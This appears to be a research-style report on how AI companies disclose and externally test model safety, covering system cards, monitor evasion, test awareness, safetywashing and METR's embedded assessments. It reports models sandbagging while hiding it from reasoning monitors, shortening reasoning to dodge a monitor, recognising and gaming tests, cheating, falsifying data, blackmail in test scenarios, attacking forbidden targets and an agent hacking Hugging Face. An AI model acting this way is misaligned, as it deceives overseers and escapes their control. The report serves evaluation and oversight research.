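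To judge the test, a reader would also need examples of the bugs, the marking rules, and how many attempts and how much computing power Astra had. All the bugs come from private experiments, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. OpenAI does not explain how it weighed the other four results. It writes that Astra "performs strongly" at coding for its hardware and beats its predecessor at training small models, but gives no rule for when strong results across several tests would add up to High.

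The system card also lacks evidence that Astra was trying on the debugging test. On a different private coding test, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught none of the cases, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. There is no sign that Astra held back on the debugging test, but a low score is weaker evidence of low ability when the company can't reliably tell whether the model was sandbagging.

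An independent test would help with several of these problems. The card includes outside testers' findings on biology, cyberattacks, alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) and how easy Astra is to monitor, but none on self-improvement.

OpenAI's conclusion may well be right. Astra apparently failed to fix nine bugs that the company's researchers had fixed, which is evidence that it could not yet replace them at this work. But readers have to trust OpenAI's judgment that nine failures are enough to rate the model below High.

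### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues studied laws that make AI companies describe their training data, and found three gaps that can stop the disclosures from working. One is the specification gap, between what a disclosure is for and what it contains. California, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. That tells someone little about whether a company used her medical records, because she would need some way to search the data.

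System cards have the same problem. A reader of the self-improvement section wants to know whether Astra could dangerously accelerate AI research, but the section only reports a score on a private debugging test. This gap may be even wider for system cards than for disclosures under California's data law, because the law at least lists what a company must describe, while companies largely choose the tests that go into a card.

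The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is accurate. Nobody can tell from questioning a model whether people agreed to the use of their data. System cards are somewhat easier to check because many of their claims are about how a model behaves, and outsiders can test some of these once the model is released. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, because it had set up the test incorrectly. An outsider could in principle have found that mistake by running HealthBench, but only OpenAI could have found a similar mistake in the debugging test.

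Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that disclosed data is genuine and checking that the disclosure is complete. Checking completeness is very difficult when outsiders don't know what to look for. The same is true of system cards. An outsider who reruns a public test might confirm a good score, but wouldn't discover a bad score that the company never published.

The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing what anyone does. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that most people neither understand nor use the information in mandatory disclosures. Few customers are likely to read 200-page system cards. But journalists and researchers do read them, and recent disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that these readers can be enough for a card to have an effect.

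### When companies publish bad news

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, published on 9 June, disclosed that the company had added safeguards affecting people who used the model to develop frontier AI. Fable's main filters, for biology and cybersecurity, told users when they had blocked something. Critics feared that the new safeguards would instead make some answers worse without notice, leading AI researchers to suspect sabotage whenever the model gave a strange result. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story and complained that it was "under the fold" in the system card.

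By 11 June, Anthropic had changed how the safeguards behaved and rewritten the card to match. The timing suggests the criticism had an effect. If Anthropic had left the safeguards out of the card, users might have taken much longer to discover them. The impact gap was therefore small in this case, although critics had to find the passage first.

Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before they answer. OpenAI reported that this had become less reliable with Astra. Testers asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning may be able to keep evidence of misbehavior out of it.

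In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target. When testers mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote less, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. The card also includes a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of a difficult hacking exercise. The number fell to 2 in 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet.

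The next day, The Next Web published *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), whose headline continued that the model "admits it is better at hiding". On 9 September, OpenAI added more warnings about the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart that it thought was confusing. It had released Astra despite the findings, but extended its internal monitoring to most outside use of the model. It also promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it found new ways to show that its models behave well.

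These disclosures are better evidence of good faith than high scores are, because a company that only wanted approval would have left them out. Anthropic made a similar disclosure in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But a company gives up little by disclosing a problem if it can release the model anyway. OpenAI's findings about monitoring would be stronger evidence of responsibility if the company had stated how bad the findings would have to be for it to hold a model back.

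### Models that recognise tests

Models tend to behave differently when they recognise a test. This was already a concern in September 2025, when Anthropic reported low rates of deception for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which had tested the model, could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model recognised the tests (Fortune, 2025). The following March, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

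The problem has since spread to Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a lab called Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognize safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

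Recognizing a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how, on a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the test and decrypted the answers.

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across all of Apollo's tests, in about half of the runs where Astra reasoned for longest, it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

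OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (3 December 2026). The article also lists methods OpenAI uses alongside fixed tests, including monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

A month earlier, two OpenAI researchers had measured how much test results differ from real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings or restrictions during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved safely less often in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test.

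Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation lies in the purpose a model attributes to a test. Telling models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose changed their results substantially, and telling them a false purpose changed the results in the opposite direction. A model that treats a task as a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work.

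Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to react differently, behaving better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated 34% of the time on a task with a tempting way to cheat, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took just a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. Still, if test results can be too pessimistic for one model and too optimistic for another, readers cannot correct for this by adjusting every score in the same direction.

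Companies can reduce the problem of models recognising tests by making the tests more like real work. For the Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

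That is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor at this kind of work. But OpenAI could remove only the cases in which a model wrote that it suspected a test, and nobody knows how often Astra recognised one without mentioning it. OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra has unusual control over what it writes in its reasoning.

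## Released evaluation data: what outsiders can reproduce

OpenAI kept its debugging test for Astra private, but companies have released more material for some other tests. How much outsiders can check depends on whether they get summary scores, test questions, grading code, full transcripts or access to the exact model the company tested.

### What each kind of release lets outsiders check

Summary scores are the least a company can release. OpenAI (2025) posts some on its public safety evaluations hub, including results from a test of whether a model follows a developer's instructions when a user tries to persuade it not to. Readers can compare models, but have to trust that OpenAI ran the test properly and posted every result.

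Released test questions help outsiders judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to. BBQ, a public test of social bias, includes a question in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and scoring rules. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

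Outsiders who have the questions may still get different results. Three of the models and 14 of the benchmarks had also appeared in HELM, an earlier large study, so Desai and colleagues compared how the two studies ranked the models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, where a model's written answer had to match a stored one exactly. This is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the new ones did not. The comparison is rough because it covers only three models, but it suggests that a company should release its exact prompts along with its questions.

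A benchmark's grading code can reveal a bad scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. The headline score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right and R is the share of unsafe records it catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a P of 0.527 and an R of 1, for a score of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this program outscored five of 21 models.

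Outsiders who have the transcripts of an evaluation can mark the answers again and see how a model failed. In one transcript that OpenAI published, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password, then revealed the password while explaining why it would not respond. To establish how often this happens, outsiders would need the full set of transcripts rather than a few chosen examples, and they would have to trust that the set was complete.

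Access to the exact model would let outsiders rerun the test or run a better one. But most people reach commercial models through a company's servers, and the company can change what runs there. Wang and colleagues released logs that let anyone repeat their analysis, but warned that a new run might not use the same model versions. Outsiders also usually get the model with all its safeguards on and can't examine its internal workings. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to do so to find some risks.

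### Petri and the 2025 exchange of tests

Anthropic released Petri, one of its testing tools, in October 2025. A user gives Petri a short instruction about what to look for, such as deception. One AI model then invents a scenario and plays it out over many turns with the model being tested, and another model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders can now use a version of the tool behind some of Anthropic's system card results.

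*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports an outside check of Petri that compared ordinary models with copies whose refusal training had been removed. Given one transcript of each kind, Petri would score the altered model's as more "concerning" over 99% of the time. This is good evidence that Petri can detect a large difference in behaviour, but it does not confirm any score that Anthropic has published for Claude. Petri's own developers found its absolute scores unstable and its comparisons between models more informative.

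Teams using Petri may also run different tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) left out 32 of the 181 instructions released with Petri 2.0, some because they triggered content filters. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so Anthropic no longer controls a tool it uses to assess its own models.

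Outsiders have also reused scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, in which a model gets the chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models on them. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Another grader gave the models almost the same scores as the first, but results from the two halves of the test agreed only moderately, so the ranking depends partly on which scenarios a tester picks.

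In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, which an ordinary outsider could not have arranged. They published their findings together that August.

On OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions over a user's, slightly ahead of o3. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although in one scenario the gap closed once OpenAI allowed for its automated grader's mistakes. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to draw out false statements. Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models and the other three more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic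 and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models matched what OpenAI had found internally, and that the findings on misuse broadly matched problems it was already working on. So a competitor with little incentive to be lenient partly confirmed OpenAI's findings, but it did not reproduce them, because Anthropic ran its own tests. OpenAI also warned against close comparisons, because its testers had written some of the prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and Claude may have had different weaknesses.

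OpenAI published results in which a rival beat it, but it had already launched GPT-5 by then, so the unfavorable results were mostly about older models. Third parties without the companies' internal tests could not reproduce the findings.

### Measuring safetywashing

Even a result that anyone can reproduce may be weak evidence about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test whether a safety benchmark mostly measures a model's general capabilities. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

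They then calculated the table's first principal component, the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Each model's total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ, is its capability score. These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model.

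| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Bias when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
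| Sycophancy | Not just repeating a user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top four safety benchmarks in the table tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. A company could expect to improve its score on any of those four by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem. However, more capable models did worse on the benchmarks for sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

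The choice of metric can cause the problem, as it can with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy. It gives the first model 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and Brier scores, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone.

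Ren and colleagues also accused companies of publicly presenting benchmark scores as evidence of safety when they weren't. Google DeepMind, for example, reported scores on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, though BBQ includes those questions as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. This may not have been deliberate, but Ren and colleagues think companies do report such scores to look responsible, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.

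A safety property can still matter when its benchmark shows a high correlation. People are better off with models that repeat fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. The objection is to a company taking credit for safety work when the improvement would have happened anyway. A benchmark with a low correlation can still be a bad one, because a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

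Later studies support the claim for some kinds of test. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, but refusal tests did not follow this pattern. Their findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. But they also found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its results better than its subject did, so some of the correlations Ren and colleagues found may come from shared formats such as multiple choice.

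Tests of what models do show a weak or inconsistent link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. In Wang and colleagues' study, models that knew more were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour across 21 models. That correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. Two of their safety benchmarks also had an apparent trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it vanished across 18. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is also small, so their exact figures deserve some caution.

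### The case for publishing evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on outside investigations at METR, argues that the current interest in auditing AI companies is premature. She is mainly concerned with the risk of humans losing control of AI. Permanently reducing that risk will probably require technical standards that apply to every company, but nobody can write sensible standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and whether those measures work. Companies' claims on these questions are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, so Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first.

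Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods. They struggle to do this now because private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult, and system cards leave out the practical details. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could help decide how much risk is acceptable. Readers could also look at the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions to tell whether the evaluator was rigorous or just friendly.

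The argument for transparency is strongest where experts disagree about what the evidence means. If a company publishes only its conclusion that a model is safe, an outside scientist can do little except decide whether to trust it. Still, Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and companies may insist on redactions. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code, so outsiders could examine METR's reasoning but not repeat its analysis.

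Published evidence may also describe a different model from the one people use. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that even when a testing tool is open source, outsiders can't confirm that the company tested the system they are using or that a transcript is complete. A company can change a model without changing its name. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, proposes that companies publish a hash for each version. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. Companies would also record their system card tests on sealed hardware and deposit a copy of the model, to be revealed on a schedule fixed in advance. Anyone could then check the copy against the hash and the transcripts.

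This would make it much harder for a company to test one model and release another. But the company could still run a test ten times in private and record the best attempt, unless it also had to register each test before running it.

### Reasons for withholding it

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. A detailed question about growing a pathogen, with a model's correct answer, could help someone trying to cause harm, and a transcript of a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. Tang warns that releasing a model's files can also create risks, such as fraud if SpaceXAI released its recommendation system's files on their own.

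Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are very expensive to produce and easy to copy. Tests built from a company's own research, like OpenAI's debugging test, could reveal what its researchers are working on. This complicates Cotra's argument, because the practical details that would let competitors copy a safety method may also help them build better models.

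Publishing a test can also ruin it, because models may then be trained on its questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who peeked at an exam. The model's high score no longer shows what it can do. Keeping a test private makes it useful for longer, but outsiders can't check the results as easily and have to trust them.

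These reasons don't justify withholding everything. A company can state the threshold for a test and explain how it chose that threshold without revealing any questions. It could also publish harmless tests once it stops using them, when leaks no longer matter, as OpenAI might have done with some of the tests it dropped for Astra.

Outside evaluators usually have to show the company their questions, or the company has to hand over its model. Google DeepMind announced a partial solution in August 2026. In a pilot, the questions and the model were encrypted and loaded into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer, on Google's cloud. Both sides approved the code beforehand, and the hardware confirmed that the enclave was running it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights of Gemini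 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google never saw their prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined, which made the software, had run a trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in 2024, but it used only public material.

The method deals well with leaked tests and stolen models, but it does not give the public the evidence Cotra wants. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run, so readers have to trust AVERI's grading of that test instead of Google's.

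## External testing: access, independence and control over findings

A test of a finished model shows little about how the company uses its unreleased models or whether its staff act on warnings. To learn about these things, evaluators need access to employees, records and internal systems. The company decides how much access they get, and it usually has some say over what they publish.

### Three depths of scrutiny

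Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, the connection software developers normally use to send it questions. Some review a company's risk report and see part of the unpublished evidence behind it. The deepest access so far comes from embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

| Type of scrutiny | What evaluators can see | Time | Company's control over findings |
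|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model's answers and sometimes its reasoning | Three days for Apollo's test of Astra | Depends on the contract |
| Reviewing a risk report | The full report, and sometimes internal documents and staff | Often several rounds of comments | Anthropic could veto a METR review published in October 2026 |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents | Six days to three weeks in the early cases | Under its newest terms, Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |

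METR has done all three kinds of work. It doesn't accept cash from AI companies for any of it, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners that have given it access and free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model.

### Testing a model before release

METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI released it, and used another AI to read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of the model cheating.

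METR also needed some facts that it couldn't get by questioning the model. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, for example, METR would have learned little from finding none there. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions behind its tests, and the answers made it more confident in the results. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the public account left out: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions, but they kept readers from seeing exactly what OpenAI had told METR.

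Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late. The OpenAI system that hacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so no test of a final version could have caught the problem. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that models can recognise tests. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

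METR partly addressed this problem in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

### Reviewing a company's own argument

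When METR reviews a risk report, it checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR first did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing significantly to a catastrophe by acting on its own. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. The argument depended mainly on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

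Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique of the report by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also interviewed key employees and sent the company written questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. The process assumed that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it would not have worked against a company that deliberately tried to game it. METR couldn't publish the answers to its checklist.

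An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. METR still thought Opus 4 might act on bad goals "instinctively", without reasoning about them in a way Anthropic's tests would reveal. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

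Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the report's redactions, which METR found small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, but it did not publish the estimate. METR's judgement on the redactions offered some assurance, but only to readers who trusted METR.

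METR was more critical of the next report on AI research. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

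METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. That agreement alone doesn't show most of what METR found. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote a second review for the corrected version, but recommended that readers use the original.

The terms of these reviews have sometimes heavily favoured the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it entirely. Anthropic made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, the METR team made small changes but kept all its conclusions. The team called the review relatively lightweight because it was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report.

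Anthropic's restraint in this case is limited evidence of how it generally uses its veto, because the public might never hear of a review that a company had blocked. A company that vetoed the two harshest of ten reviews and left the other eight alone would appear to have a perfect record.

### The first embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, traces the practice to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic received a 26-page report, but some METR staff could read only a redacted version. METR expected the work to help Anthropic improve its monitoring.

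The next assessment followed the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its AI agents had behaved. Charnock and colleagues describe several limits on the investigation. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than a few people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

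In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access even if its competitors did not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent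 chez Anthropic* (2026). These terms are a real improvement on those of the review that METR published five days after the announcement, which it had agreed to beforehand.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators could make it harder for Anthropic to drop a critical one unnoticed, although Anthropic still chooses them all.

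OpenAI has allowed at least one more visit. On 22 October, METR published an account of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They too found several new vulnerabilities. This was a fixed project, however. METR's list of published work up to 5 November includes no ongoing assessment at OpenAI like the one at Anthropic, so Altman's promise appears to be at an earlier stage than Amodei's.

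### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR's most revealing work so far concerns whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data.

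Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than in an ordinary review of a risk report. It shared test scores for unreleased models, details of how it trained them, and figures on staffing and computing power. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave more than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

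Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers tasks with clear criteria for success. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted separate rates of improvement to the scores from before and after October 2025, and the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

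The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR made other reasonable choices, such as assuming a different spread of difficulty among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

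Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, AI may not be the only cause. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considered this estimate very uncertain. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for a training run, and the experiment may not work.

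*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D from continuing over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for planning ahead, but also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

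Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

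Anthropic said the missing details were withheld because they could help other AI developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might well help its competitors do the same. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

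### The August risk report

METR used the same access to review what Anthropic had already told the public. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that August that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

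METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. One of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

The wording mattered because a factor of two is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was still below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models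 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

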